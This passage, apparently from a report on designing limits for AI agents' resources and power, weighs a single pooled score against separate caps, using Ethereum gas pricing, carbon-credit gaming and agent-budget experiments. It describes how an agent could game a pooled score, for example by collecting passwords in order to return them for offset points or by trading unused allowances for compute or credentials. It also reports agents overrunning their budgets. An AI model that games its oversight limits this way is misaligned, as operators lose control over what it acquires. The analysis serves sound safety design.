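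Pooling also makes mistakes in the original allowances more harmful. Under the United States' Acid Rain Program, power plants outside the scheme could join voluntarily and receive permits roughly equal to their 1988 emissions. According to Montero, many joined because they would have emitted less than their permits allowed anyway, which left them with spare permits to sell. Firms can also create a surplus on purpose, as some chemical plants did to earn carbon credits for destroying HFC-23, a waste gas. Under an aggregate limit, an agent whose tasks need few contacts can similarly exchange its unused allowance for compute or credentials.

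## What happened when Ethereum and carbon markets used one score?

Two large systems have run for years on a single score with fixed exchange rates. Ethereum, a blockchain on which people transfer money and run programs, measures computation, storage and data in one unit called gas. The carbon market under the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997, converted greenhouse gases into tonnes of carbon dioxide. Attackers found Ethereum operations that were charged too little gas for the resources they used, and some chemical plants produced more of a waste gas because the carbon market paid them to destroy it.

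### How gas works

Ethereum is a blockchain, a record of transactions that many computers, called nodes, store and check independently. A transaction can run a program, called a smart contract, and every full node has to repeat the computation. Nodes add transactions to the record in batches called blocks, and Ethereum limits the work in each block because nodes have limited processing power, storage and bandwidth.

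Ethereum's developers assign each basic operation a fixed amount of gas, which should reflect the resources it uses. A block can hold only so much gas, and users pay a fee for each unit. Gas is much like an aggregate power score, except that it measures the burden on nodes. The block limit is an aggregate limit, and the fee works like a scalar penalty whose coefficient changes with demand. Since 2021, the protocol has raised a base fee after any block that uses more than a target amount of gas, and lowered it after any block that uses less. The weights, meaning the gas assigned to each operation, change only when developers update the software that nodes run.

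*Dynamic Pricing for Non-fungible Resources* (Diamandis, Evans and colleagues, 2022) describes two problems with this design. If an operation's weight is too low, an attacker can use that operation to overload the network. The shared unit also wastes capacity. When many users want computation, the price of gas also rises for users who need only bandwidth, so a block may leave out their transactions even though the network has bandwidth to spare.

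### The attacks of 2016

In September 2016, an attacker began to exploit EXTCODESIZE, an operation that looks up the size of another program. Each call cost only 20 gas, although it required a slow read from disk. Wilcke (2016) warned in *The Ethereum network is currently undergoing a DoS attack* that the attacker was calling it about 50,000 times per block. Buterin (2016) reported in *Transaction spam attack* that these blocks could take 20 to 60 seconds to check and that the network was adding blocks at one-half to one-third of its usual rate. The nodes still agreed on the record, and the network never stopped completely.

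The attack was cheap. At 20 gas each, 50,000 lookups came to one million gas. Week in Ethereum News reported that the attacker had spent about 350 ether at one point. That was worth a few thousand dollars at the time.

Developers patched the software that nodes run, but Swende (2016) concluded in *Announcement of imminent hard fork for EIP150 gas cost changes* that the prices had to change too. Buterin (2016) set the new prices in *EIP-150*, and they took effect in October.

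| Operation | Gas before | Gas after |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a program's size | 20 | 700 |
| Look up an account's balance | 20 | 400 |
| Read a stored value | 50 | 200 |
| Call another program | 40 | 700 |
| Delete a program | 0 | 5,000 |

The same 50,000 lookups now cost 35 million gas. Raising the fee per unit of gas couldn't have corrected the prices, because looking up a program's size had to become 35 times as expensive, but reading a stored value only four times.

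The new prices didn't stay accurate either. The Ethereum proposal *EIP-1884* tracked how long nodes took to read a stored value, relative to the gas cost of the read. This ratio fell from around 67 to 23 after the 2016 change, but later climbed to about 150 because Ethereum's database had grown and each read took longer. In 2021, *EIP-2929* raised the cost of reading accounts and storage about threefold, on the grounds that the 2016 increases had been too small. The Ethereum Foundation's *Glamsterdam Repricing Impact for Smart Contract Developers* (2026) describes plans to raise these prices again.

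The weights in an agent's power score could become outdated in the same way. A credential might open a small test database when the designer chooses its weight, then a full customer database a year later. A cap on the number of credentials wouldn't adjust for the change either, but it would still limit how many the agent could collect.

Ethereum's experience is strong evidence that people will find and exploit a wrong weight, but it is weaker evidence about AI agents. The attacker wanted to slow the network down, whereas an agent has a reason to use a resource whose weight is too low only if that resource helps with the task. Ethereum also has nearly perfect meters, since every node can count the operations in a program exactly, but an agent's designer may have both wrong weights and faulty meters.

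### A price and a limit for each resource

Buterin proposed an alternative in *Multidimensional EIP 1559* (2022). Each resource $i$ gets a hard limit per block, a lower target for average use, and its own base fee $f_i$. After each block, the fee changes according to how far use, $u_i$, was from the target, $s_i$:

$$f_i \leftarrow f_i \, \exp\!\left( k\, \frac{u_i - s_i}{s_i} \right)$$

With $k = 1/8$, a block that uses twice the target raises the fee by 13%, and one that uses none of the resource lowers it by 12%.

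The separate limit and target are useful because nodes cope with sudden bursts in the use of some resources better than others. A node can receive an unusually large block without trouble, but it would run out of disk space if every block were that large. Gas can't represent this difference. In the proposal's figures, the data that users attach to transactions accounted for about 3% of the gas in an average block. An attacker could fill a block with such data, and a full block has twice the gas of an average one, so the worst case was about 67 times the average amount of data.

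Separate limits also reduce the damage from a wrong weight. Suppose each of ten operations may take up to 100 milliseconds per block, for a total of one second. If an attacker makes one operation ten times slower than its weight implies, that operation can take one second, and the block can take 1.9 seconds. Under a single limit of one second, the attacker can fill the block with the slow operation, and the block takes ten seconds. The faulty compute meter in the two-job example had a similar effect.

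### Where the prices come from

Diamandis and colleagues show how to derive such prices from a dual problem. Let $x_j$ be 1 if a block includes transaction $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $q_j$ be the transaction's value to its user and to whoever assembles the block. Each column of the matrix $A$ lists the resources that one transaction uses, so $y = Ax$ is the block's total use of each resource. The network's developers choose a loss function, $\ell(y)$, to express how bad each level of use is. Ideally, blocks would solve

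$$\max_{x,\,y}\; q^{\mathsf T} x - \ell(y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad y = Ax$$

The developers can't solve this directly because they don't know what transactions are worth to people. But if they attach a price $p_i$ to each resource, the dual function splits in two:

$$g(p) = \max_y \big( p^{\mathsf T} y - \ell(y) \big) + \max_x \big( q - A^{\mathsf T} p \big)^{\mathsf T} x$$

The first part depends only on the loss function, so the network can calculate it. Users and block builders already solve the second part by choosing the transactions that are worth most to them after fees. To improve the prices, the network only has to compare the use it observes, $Ax$, with the use it would choose at those prices, $y^\star$:

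$$p \leftarrow p + \eta\,( Ax - y^\star )$$

At the best prices, users pay exactly the extra loss their use causes. In the derivation, $x$ can be an average over many blocks, much as an agent in a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) can choose its actions at random.

The loss function determines whether the prices reproduce separate caps or a scalar penalty. If the loss is zero up to a limit for each resource and infinite above it, $y^\star$ equals the limits. If prices also cannot fall below zero, the rule is the same primal-dual update that finds the shadow prices of an agent's caps. If every unit of a resource does the same amount of harm, the loss is a weighted sum of resource use, and the best prices are the weights, whatever users want. This weighted sum is the scalar penalty, and the prices agree with the slope rule for pollution taxes.

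Diamandis and colleagues ran a small simulation comparing a single price for two resources with a separate price for each. A block could use at most 50 units of a cheap resource and 5 of an expensive one, with targets of 10 and 1. The single-price version counted each expensive unit as ten cheap ones and had a total target of 10. Over 250 blocks, separate prices kept use closer to the targets and let more transactions into each block.

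Some of this gain probably comes from the choice of targets. Meeting both separate targets uses $10 + 10 \cdot 1 = 20$ combined units, twice the single-price target. An average transaction in the simulation used 1.5 combined units, so the separate targets allowed about 13 transactions per block, while the single-price target allowed about 7.

In a second test, the researchers simulated a sudden change in demand by adding 150 valuable transactions that used almost none of the cheap resource and a lot of the expensive one. With separate prices, blocks briefly used the expensive resource up to its limit, then returned to normal. With one price, use swung above and below the target. The researchers describe the simulation as a toy experiment and call for tests under realistic conditions.

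### Ethereum's market for blobs

Ethereum opened its first separate market in March 2024. It serves rollups, systems that run transactions elsewhere and publish their data on Ethereum in 128-kilobyte packages called blobs. Nodes delete blobs after a few weeks. At launch, the protocol targeted three blobs per block and allowed at most six. Blobs have their own base fee, so a rush to run programs doesn't directly raise the price of publishing data.

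Elowsson and Buterin (2025) favour this market's design in *EIP-7999* because it gives exact control over long-run use, but they also note that fees can fall so low that the adjustment stops working well. When demand is below the target, the blob fee can drop to one wei, the smallest unit of ether. At the original maximum increase of 12.5% per block, the fee would need 176 full blocks, or about 35 minutes, to rise to a billion wei. Ethereum later added a reserve price, which stops the blob fee from falling further when it is too low relative to the fee for ordinary gas. This brings back a fixed exchange rate between the two, but only as a floor on the blob fee.

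An agent that learns shadow prices could have the same problem. If its contacts have been far below their cap for months, their price will be zero. When a new task calls for mass emailing, the price may take many updates to rise high enough to deter it. A hard cap would limit the agent during that time.

### How much capacity a single limit wastes

Under a combined limit, a block is full if it uses all of a node's capacity for computation and none of its capacity for storage. A block that uses half of each is also full, although the node could handle twice as much of both. *Going multidimensional* (2025) estimated how much room separate limits would free up, using the transactions in 5,000 consecutive blocks from March 2025. Creating stored data accounted for 30.2% of the gas, computation for 26.8% and reading stored data for 21.9%.

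The study then simulated how many more transactions would fit in a block if the protocol counted some resources separately but still charged a single gas price.

| Resources counted separately from the rest | Extra transactions per block |
|---|---|
| Bandwidth | 26% |
| Reading stored data | 50% |
| Creating stored data | 59% |
| Computation | 60% |
| Creating stored data, and computation | 145% |
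| Creating stored data, computation, and reading stored data | 241% |

These estimates are upper bounds, because the simulation assumed an unlimited supply of waiting transactions. In reality, fewer than one block in ten was more than 95% full. With one resource counted separately, demand would have had to triple to fill a typical block, and with two it would have had to grow fivefold. With three, even the highest demand tested left a typical block partly empty. The estimates also depend on how the study divided each operation's gas among the resources, which it calls a major assumption.

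A commenter objected that the gain comes largely from a higher total. If each of four resources gets a limit equal to the old combined one, a block can use four times as much gas, and nodes may need better hardware. Dividing the old limit by four would avoid this, but a run of transactions that all need the same resource would then take four times as many blocks. Anyone who replaces an aggregate limit with separate caps faces this choice. Whether the higher total is safe depends on what the resources have in common. Computing and reading from disk both take up a node's time while it checks a block, whereas stored data matters mostly because it accumulates over years.

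### Counting stored data separately

Ethereum's developers have chosen stored data as the next resource to count separately. Silva, Perez and colleagues (2025) report in *EIP-8037* that the database of accounts and contract data took up about 390 gibibytes (GiB) in January 2026. After the gas limit doubled from 30 to 60 million, the database's daily growth roughly tripled, from about 105 to 326 mebibytes. They expect that at a limit of 200 million, the database would take less than a year to pass 650 GiB, the size at which nodes begin to slow down.

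The proposal sets one price for every byte of new data. To arrive at it, Silva and colleagues chose a target of 120 GiB per year and a gas limit of 150 million. On average, blocks can devote half of that limit to new data before the fee starts to rise, and Ethereum adds 2,628,000 blocks a year, so the price per byte is

$$\frac{75{,}000{,}000 \times 2{,}628{,}000}{120 \times 2^{30}} \approx 1{,}530 \text{ gas}$$

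Creating an account becomes about seven times as expensive, and deploying a large contract about eight times.

Under a single limit, this increase would leave less room for everything else. *Two-resource metered-gas equations for EIP-8037* considers a case where new data rises from 30% to 50% of all gas. Other operations would then have only half the block, so giving new data its own limit would double the space available to them. The proposal therefore keeps two counters, one for new data and one for all other work, and a block is full when either reaches the limit. Users still pay for the sum of the two at one base fee, which responds to whichever counter is higher.

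The block limit has become two separate caps, but the exchange rate remains fixed at 1,530 gas per byte. In the discussion of *EIP-8037*, one participant pointed out that a higher gas cost can't guarantee a particular growth rate, because nobody knows how strongly users will react to it. Another post contrasted a cost that developers set with one that adapts until growth meets a target. *EIP-8037* uses a cost that developers set, and relies on the separate counter to keep growth within bounds. Those bounds move with the gas limit, and at 300 million gas the worst case is growth of 240 GiB per year.

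A cheaper route to the same result can easily undermine a new price. Creating an account from within a contract will cost 183,600 gas, but a user could have created the same account with an ordinary payment for 21,000, so a companion proposal adds the missing charge to payments. Silva and colleagues also had to protect an existing minimum charge on data-heavy transactions. Spending on computation counts towards that minimum, but they excluded spending on new stored data because users could otherwise have used the new allowance for stored data to get around the limit on transaction data.

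EIP-8037 is part of an upgrade called Glamsterdam. According to The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026), developers agreed in late November 2026 to keep the proposal unchanged, despite concerns about existing contracts. The upgrade was already running on one public test network and due on another in December, but had no date for the main network.

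### Complexity, compatibility and one maximum fee

Changing a price can break software that depends on it. ChainSecurity found that an earlier price increase affected contracts that indirectly assumed a fixed gas cost. For Glamsterdam, the Ethereum Foundation replayed past transactions under the new prices. Most gave the same result, and some needed only a higher gas limit. A small number failed even with a much higher limit, typically because programmers had written specific amounts of gas into the code. Some contracts also measure work by checking how much gas is left before and after. With separate counters, they can get a negative number, and nobody can correct the contracts already in use.

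Separate limits also complicate block builders' work of choosing which transactions go into each block. With one limit, they can take the transactions that pay most per unit of gas, but with several they have to find a combination that fits every limit, which may give builders with better software an advantage. A commenter on *Going multidimensional* worried that builders would pass over transactions that need a lot of one resource and little of the others. Elowsson and Buterin expect the effect to be small, since about 90% of blocks are below the gas limit and few would reach several limits at once.

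They are more concerned that builders could use separate limits to get around a planned rule against censorship. The rule would require builders to include certain transactions unless the block was full. A builder could fill one cheap resource with dummy transactions, then claim there was no room for the others. Their proposal therefore doesn't accept a lack of room for transaction data as a reason to leave out these transactions.

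Users want the simpler option of setting one maximum fee. Suppose a transaction needs 100 units of each of two resources, which both cost 5 per unit, and the user sets a maximum of 6 per unit for each, or 1,200 in total. If the prices then move to 7 and 3, the transaction still costs 1,000, but the network rejects it because one price is above the user's maximum. EIP-7999 would replace the separate maximums with a single budget for all resources, while keeping a separate price and block limit for each resource. The proposal was still a draft in May 2026.

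This division makes sense because the user cares only about the total cost, while a node can't use spare bandwidth to make up for a full disk. A company that runs an AI agent could likewise set one budget in dollars for everything it pays for, such as computing time and subscriptions. That budget would limit spending but wouldn't measure the danger of giving the agent a password.

### Carbon credits for a waste gas

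The carbon market shows that a single score can go wrong even if its exchange rate is about right. HFC-23 is a by-product of making HCFC-22, a refrigerant and raw material for plastics. Scientists estimated that, over a century, a tonne of HFC-23 warms the climate as much as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, a plant in a developing country could therefore earn 11,700 credits by destroying one tonne. European companies bought these credits to cover their own carbon dioxide emissions.

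At 10 euros per credit, destroying a tonne of HFC-23 earned 117,000 euros and cost less than 11,700 euros. In *Is the global carbon market working?* (2007), Michael Wara estimated that the credits would be worth about 4.7 billion euros, while paying plants directly to capture and destroy the gas would cost about 100 million euros. He also calculated that plants could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from selling the refrigerant.

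This gave plants a reason to produce more waste. If a plant makes 3 tonnes of HFC-23 for every 100 tonnes of refrigerant, the credits bring in 3,510 euros per tonne of refrigerant. If it halves the waste, it loses 1,755 euros of that. To prevent abuse, the scheme excluded new plants and limited both the amount of refrigerant and the rate of waste that could earn credits.

These limits helped but left room for manipulation. Lambert Schneider's *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (2011) found that some plants had produced less HFC-23 during periods when they couldn't claim credits for it. The evidence is clearer from Russia, which took part in a related scheme. Schneider and Anja Kollmuss's *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects in Russia* (2015) studied every project there that destroyed HFC-23 or sulphur hexafluoride, another powerful greenhouse gas. All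 of them produced waste gas at unprecedented levels once extra waste could earn extra credits. The European Union stopped accepting credits for HFC-23 in 2013.

A later scientific estimate put the rate at 14,800, so 11,700 wasn't too high as a measure of warming. The trouble came from combining it with two other features of the market. Because credits for HFC-23 could replace cuts in carbon dioxide, their price reflected the cost of cutting carbon dioxide, which was many times higher than the cost of destroying HFC-23. In a separate market for HFC-23, competition would probably have pushed the price down towards the cost of destruction. The scheme also paid for reductions from a starting level that the plants could raise. A tax on emissions would have avoided this, since a plant that made an extra tonne and destroyed it would have earned nothing.

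A power score that only penalizes an agent for what it holds is like the tax, so it doesn't reward the agent for acquiring things in order to give them up. Adding credits for restraint can create that incentive. If an agent earns 5 points for every password it returns and can get passwords easily, it can collect them just to return them and use the points to offset more compute. An operator who bases next month's limits on this month's use creates a similar incentive, under either separate caps or a pooled score. But with separate caps, an agent that inflates its password use can gain only a higher password limit.

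## What do experiments with learning agents show?

Learning agents find the weak points in a score by trial and error, so experiments with them could test the two designs more directly than markets do. But few experiments compare a pooled score with separate limits. Most compare a fixed penalty with a learned one, or test whether an agent can keep to a budget. The results relevant to pooling tend to favour keeping quantities separate, though they come from small simulations and none measures an agent's power.

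### Impact as a separate objective

Attainable utility preservation subtracts a penalty for side effects from the task reward. In *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021) instead trained an agent that learned separate estimates of its future task reward and its future impact on the environment, and used both to choose each action.

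The impact reward came from a potential, a number attached to each state of the environment. At each step, the agent received the change in that number. If later steps count as much as earlier ones, a disturbance that the agent undoes doesn't change its total impact reward. The designer doesn't have to write a separate penalty for every possible side effect.

The agent combined the two estimates using rules based on lexicographic ordering, which ranks options by one criterion and uses a second only to break ties. Under one such rule, all actions that meet an impact threshold count as tied on impact, and the agent picks the one with the most task reward, so the threshold works much like a cap.

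Suppose an agent can choose among three actions with impacts of 4, 9 and 14 and task values of 30, 50 and 80. With an impact threshold of 10, it takes the second action. A fixed penalty per unit of impact can't lead to the same choice, because the rate would have to be above 6 for the second action to beat the third and below 4 for it to beat the first.

The researchers compared these rules with ordinary Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the future reward of each action, in several small test environments. The agent received a reward for the task, while the researchers scored its behaviour on a second, hidden measure of what they wanted. With threshold rules, the agent could find policies that balanced doing the task against limiting its impact. During learning, though, it sometimes stopped doing anything useful because the risk of crossing the threshold seemed too high.

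Vamplew and colleagues also found that noisy estimates interfere with rules of this kind, a problem earlier work hadn't reported. In the example, if the estimated impact of the middle action varies between 7 and 11, the agent keeps switching between that action and the first one. Under a penalty, the same error would only raise or lower the action's score a little. A cap can therefore be less stable than a penalty when the agent learns to follow it from its own estimates. Outside software that counts the resource exactly avoids this problem.

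This early work used a single measure of impact. It compared agents that take impact into account with one that doesn't, so it provides no evidence about whether to pool several resources.

### Two trade-offs out of ten

The three actions above form a dent in the trade-off curve. In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, Shah and Jeewa (2025) tested weighted sums on Deep Sea Treasure, a standard task with a curve of the same shape. MORL stands for multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which the reward is a list of numbers instead of one. The agent steers a submarine to one of ten treasures. More distant treasures are worth more, but each step adds a time penalty of 1. The shortest route to each treasure is a sensible trade-off, because no other plan is better on both value and time.

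They compared three methods over ten trials:

- A **weighted sum** of treasure and time has the same form as the scalar penalty.
- **Chebyshev scalarisation** measures how far each objective falls short of the best value seen so far, multiplies by the weights, and picks the action whose largest shortfall is smallest. It resembles the far end of the family of limits between a sum and separate caps.
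- **Pareto Q-learning** uses no weights and keeps track of every trade-off that nothing else beats.

The first two methods each used 11 different weightings, from all the weight on treasure to all the weight on time.

| Method | Trade-offs found, out of 10 | Hypervolume, out of 801.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2 | 777.7 |
| Chebyshev scalarisation | 3 | 779.3 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.8 |

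The weighted sum found only the nearest and farthest treasures. With later steps counting for less, the nearest is worth 1 and takes 1 unit of time, while the farthest is worth 18.61 and takes 8.64. With a penalty of about 2.3 per unit of time, both score −1.3, while a treasure in between, worth 13.71 and taking 8.33 units, scores −5.5. The farthest treasure scores highest under a lower penalty and the nearest under a higher one, so the one in between never scores highest. With a cap of 8.4 units of time, the agent would select it at once.

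Hypervolume measures how much of the space of possible outcomes a set of trade-offs covers. The two extremes alone cover 97% of the maximum, so a researcher who looked only at hypervolume would hardly notice that the other eight trade-offs were missing. Both weighted methods also lost some trade-offs they had found earlier in training.

In a second task, Four-Room, the weighted sum did better than Chebyshev scalarisation. The agent collects three kinds of shapes on its way to a goal, and nobody knows the full set of best trade-offs. With 64 weightings, the weighted sum reached a hypervolume of 71.4, compared with 49 for Chebyshev scalarisation. It also found more trade-offs, although the paper gives the counts as 14 and 11 in its text and as 12 and 9 in its results table. The two methods found entirely different sets of trade-offs. Pareto Q-learning wasn't practical because it stores values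 for every action in every state, and Four-Room has too many state-action pairs.

These results are evidence about the scalar penalty, not caps, because no agent had a limit on time or anything else. They confirm that a designer can try many weights and still miss most of the sensible trade-offs. The Four-Room results also show that a rule closer to separate caps isn't always easier for an agent to learn with.

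### Fixed and learned multipliers

A designer who wants to meet one limit needs only a multiplier that leads to the right trade-off, not every possible trade-off. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured how hard such a multiplier is to find in eight simulated robot tasks. In four, a small robot moves around a flat surface, for example to reach a goal or push an object, while avoiding certain areas or objects. In the other four, jointed robots move forward as fast as they can under a speed limit. Each task has a single cost for unsafe behaviour.

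For each task, the researchers trained agents with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, ten times each, and used the results to estimate which multiplier should meet a given limit. They then compared that multiplier with two methods that adjust it during training, the ordinary primal-dual update and a controller-style update. The second adds a term that responds directly to the current excess, as industrial controllers do. With two limits per task, there were 16 cases.

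Judging by the reported average costs, the fixed multiplier met the limit in 9 cases, the primal-dual update in 12 and the controller-style update in 9. Even a multiplier chosen after 25 attempts could leave the average cost far from the limit. In the Circle task, the average cost was 4.75 against a limit of 25, so the agent used less than a fifth of its allowance. In a task with a simulated ant, it was 506 against a limit of 400.

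Learned multipliers also failed to enforce the limits. In the goal-reaching task, the controller-style update ended at 27.5 when the limit was 10, and all three methods exceeded a limit of 25. Results varied so much between runs that a method could meet the limit on average but exceed it in some runs. Spoor and colleagues conclude that no method is consistently best. They tested the controller-style update with only one group of settings, and preliminary results with a second learning algorithm gave different trade-off curves.

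The slope of those curves is the shadow price, and it changes a lot within a task. In Circle, the curve is steep below a cost of about 20 and nearly flat above that. In Hopper, where a robot hops on one leg, it is steep below 25, flatter up to about 300, and steeper again above that. If the steeper section above 300 is real, the curve has a dent, but the researchers suspect that smoothing over very uneven runs distorted some of their results for this task.

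The study gives modest support to a limit with an adjustable penalty coefficient over a fixed coefficient. It provides no evidence on pooling, because it has only one quantity to limit.

### One critic or several

Many reinforcement learning methods train an actor, which chooses actions, alongside a critic, which estimates how much reward or cost will follow from each situation. The actor uses these estimates to learn which actions turned out better than expected. When an agent learns under several limits, the designer can train one mixed critic on the task reward minus all the weighted costs, or dedicated critics for the reward and for each cost.

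*Why Dedicated Critics* (ICML 2026) proves that a mixed critic gives biased estimates because the quantity it is supposed to estimate changes whenever the prices change. Dedicated critics don't have this bias.

The two-job example shows how the drift does damage. In the training step described earlier, the policy did 10 analysis jobs and 6 outreach jobs, worth 110 in total, and used 46 GPU-hours and 18 contacts. At the old prices of 1.5 and 1.2, its value after charges was

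$$110 - 1.5 \cdot 46 - 1.2 \cdot 18 = 19.4$$

The step changed the prices to 1.8 and 0.9, so the correct value became

$$110 - 1.8 \cdot 46 - 0.9 \cdot 18 = 11$$

A mixed critic trained with the old penalty weights still gives 19.4. It also still counts one more outreach job as a loss of 0.1 when it is now a gain of 0.5, so it steers the agent away from outreach until it has learned the new values. By then the weights may have changed again. The dedicated critics' estimates of 110, 46 and 18 don't depend on the weights, so the agent only has to combine them using the new weights.

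The paper tests this in a simple example and in realistic simulations of power systems with several operating constraints. In the power-system simulations, agents with dedicated critics satisfied the constraints, while those with a mixed critic did not.

The experiment shows that adding everything into one number can cause violations even when each quantity has its own limit. It doesn't compare separate caps with an aggregate limit, because both kinds of agent had separate limits. Fixing the weights of a scalar penalty would avoid the drift, but then the weights couldn't adjust to meet the limits.

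### Language models that estimate three budgets

Simulated robots learn about costs over millions of steps, whereas a language-model agent usually gets its budget as an instruction and has to judge how much a task will take. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested that judgement in four settings. Three had a single budget of tokens or turns, and the fourth, Warehouse, had separate limits on dollars spent, weeks elapsed and storage space used.

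In Warehouse, the model managed stock for 24 weeks in a simulated supply chain based on real company data. The limits interacted. Holding more stock raised revenue but filled the warehouse, and borrowing provided cash immediately but required repayment later.

Each model first did the task without a budget. The researchers then replayed the run up to a certain turn and asked the same model how much more it would need to finish. The model had to give a range or declare the task impossible. This measures the ability to estimate separately from the ability to do the task. But no model had to stay within a limit while it worked, so the experiment did not test whether models obey limits.

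Gemini 3.1 Pro made the best estimates of the five models in Warehouse. When the target was within reach, its range contained the true amount 50.2% of the time, compared with 35.9% for Claude Opus 4.7, 24.7% for GPT-5.2 Instant, and 17.3% for both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-235B. For storage space, the models mostly beat a simple rule that assumes a constant rate of use, especially early on, but for money the rule was often just as good.

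In all four settings, every model underestimated what it still needed more often than it overestimated it. In runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted that success was possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Stopping a run as soon as the model predicted that success was impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

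Training also helped a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which learned to give ranges for Warehouse spending that were right 78.5% of the time. But models trained on one task kept only 17% to 36% of their score on another.

An agent that underestimates its needs will run into a hard cap partway through its work. With three separate caps, any one of them can stop it, and spare capacity under the other two doesn't help. An aggregate limit would let the agent cover a shortage of storage with unspent money. Lin and colleagues didn't test this because they kept their limits independent. For further work, they suggest budgets that an agent can trade across dimensions.

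### A separate constraint for each budget size

Models don't reliably stay within a budget just because they can see it. Lamb and colleagues tested two versions of Qwen3.5 that could see their remaining budget at every turn. With a budget of 36 steps and no further training, the 9-billion-parameter model finished only 37% of tasks within budget, and the 4-billion-parameter model finished only 19%.

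Each agent then trained on six budget sizes for one resource. As mentioned earlier, the objectives with learned prices limit overspending at each size separately. If $C$ is the amount the agent spends and $\delta$ is the permitted rate of overspending, the rule is

$$P(C > b \mid \text{the budget is } b) \le \delta \quad \text{for every budget size } b$$

Suppose $\delta$ is 5% and the six budget sizes occur equally often. Under one pooled constraint, the agent could overspend in 30% of runs with the smallest budget and never with the other five, because the average would be 5%. A user who always sets the smallest budget would then have a very unreliable agent. A separate constraint for each size prevents this, although the agent can still overspend more often on hard tasks if it overspends less often on easy ones with the same budget.

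This argument has the same form as the one for separate resource caps, but with budget sizes in place of resources. The experiment compares different ways of punishing overspending, but it doesn't test this argument because none of the eleven training objectives used a pooled constraint. The table shows how far six of the objectives fell, on average, below the best one at each budget in the share of tasks that the agent completed within budget.

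| Rule during training | Average shortfall (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Learned price for overspending, plus a penalty for its size | 2.9 |
| No reward if the agent overspends | 3.3 |
| Reward of −1 if the agent overspends | 6.0 |
| Learned price for overspending alone | 7.5 |
| The run stops at the budget | 7.6 |
| Penalty for the size of overspending alone | 14.0 |

A learned penalty rate for each budget size worked well only when combined with a penalty based on the amount used, and withholding the reward from agents that went over budget did nearly as well. Letting agents overrun during training and then withholding the reward also worked better than stopping them at the limit. An agent that is always stopped at the limit never learns from what happens after crossing it. A designer could therefore leave a cap unenforced in the simulator and enforce it strictly once the agent does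 real work.

The agents kept much of their skill when given budgets they hadn't seen in training, and when given step budgets in a different set of personal-assistant tasks. But most comparisons rest on a single training run per objective, with two sizes of one model family in simulated environments. No agent complied perfectly, and Lamb and colleagues say a strict budget still needs a cutoff. They leave to future work agents that manage tokens, tool calls and steps together.

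### Dividing budgets among helpers

A reliable cutoff has to come from software outside the model. Ye and Tan begin with a case from late 2025 in which two agents in a research system kept asking each other for clarification. Nobody noticed for eleven days, and the bill came to $47,000.

Their remedy, an agent contract, sets a budget for each resource, such as 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services and $5. After each action, software adds up what the agent has used and ends the run as soon as any budget runs out. Like the tree-search method described earlier, it measures how close the agent is to a limit by the resource with the largest share of its budget used.

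The rule that helpers' budgets can't add up to more than the parent's applies to each resource $r$ separately. What all the agents $j$ use together must stay within the original budget:

$$\sum_j c_j^{(r)} \le B^{(r)}$$

The agent can divide a budget equally, by the expected difficulty of each part, or by request, and it typically keeps 10% to 15% in reserve. When a helper finishes, any budget it hasn't used returns to a shared pool. A helper that adds its own helpers has to divide its share in the same way, so extra layers of delegation can't increase the total budget.

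Suppose an agent has 100,000 tokens and 30 web searches. It keeps a tenth of each and gives each of three helpers 30,000 tokens and 9 searches. The first helper uses 18,000 tokens and all 9 searches. Its 12,000 spare tokens go back to the pool, which then holds 22,000 tokens and 3 searches. Under the contract, other helpers can use unused tokens or searches from the pool, but they can't exchange one for the other.

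In one experiment, two agents wrote and reviewed code for 70 programming problems. Under a contract that limited them to 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision, they used 3,461 tokens on average. With no token limit and up to six rounds, they used 34,606. They solved 52.9% of the problems with the contract and 60% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

The token cap probably explains little of the saving. A typical run under contract used only 7% of its token allowance, so the cap did not constrain it. The tighter limit on rounds and the budget reminders in the prompts are more likely causes.

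A second experiment gave 50 research topics to a team of three agents. The agents' budgets never added up to more than the total budget, as the software was meant to guarantee. But one agent used 56,000 tokens against a budget of 40,000 before the software stopped it. Ye and Tan acknowledge that a call's token count is available only when the call ends. A cap can therefore block the next call but can't stop one that is already running, although a maximum length for each answer limits the overrun.

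These experiments mostly compare agents with and without contracts. They show that caps can restrain agents, but none of them includes an aggregate limit, so they don't show that separate caps work better than an aggregate limit.

### Sixty-three budget overruns

Budgets also fail outside the laboratory. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) documents 63 confirmed cases of agents overspending in 21 open-source projects between 2023 and 2026. Each case rests on a public report with a quotation from a user or developer. The most severe involved about $2,150. Another 47 entries record related problems, mostly developers admitting that their software has no proper way to limit spending and users asking for one.

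The catalogue shows that the problem recurs, but not how common it is, because the search favoured projects whose users had reported it. It also leaves out closed commercial products. Two people classified the entries independently to check the categories. They agreed well on which entries were bugs and which were requests (Cohen's kappa of 0.84, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). They agreed much less on the mechanism behind each entry (0.44), so Khan treats the breakdown by mechanism as exploratory.

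Eleven of the incidents involve the delegation error mentioned earlier, in which two programs count the same money as available. If two programs both count the same 10 dollars in an account and each spends 8, they spend 16 dollars in total, although each followed the rule.

Khan reproduced this error in an experiment. Helpers that shared a balance without coordination overspent in all 30 runs. Three versions that were more careful each ran 30 times without overspending. One of them used an ordinary counter with a lock, which makes each helper wait until the previous one has updated the balance.

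Khan's solution is a library for the programming language Rust. Programs that use it won't compile if they copy a budget or use one they have already handed over. A correct counter controls spending equally well, so the library's advantage is that programmers can't forget the lock. With a single agent, even a four-line counter was enough. In a separate test with a tight cap, the library, the counter and Ye and Tan's contracts performed about equally.

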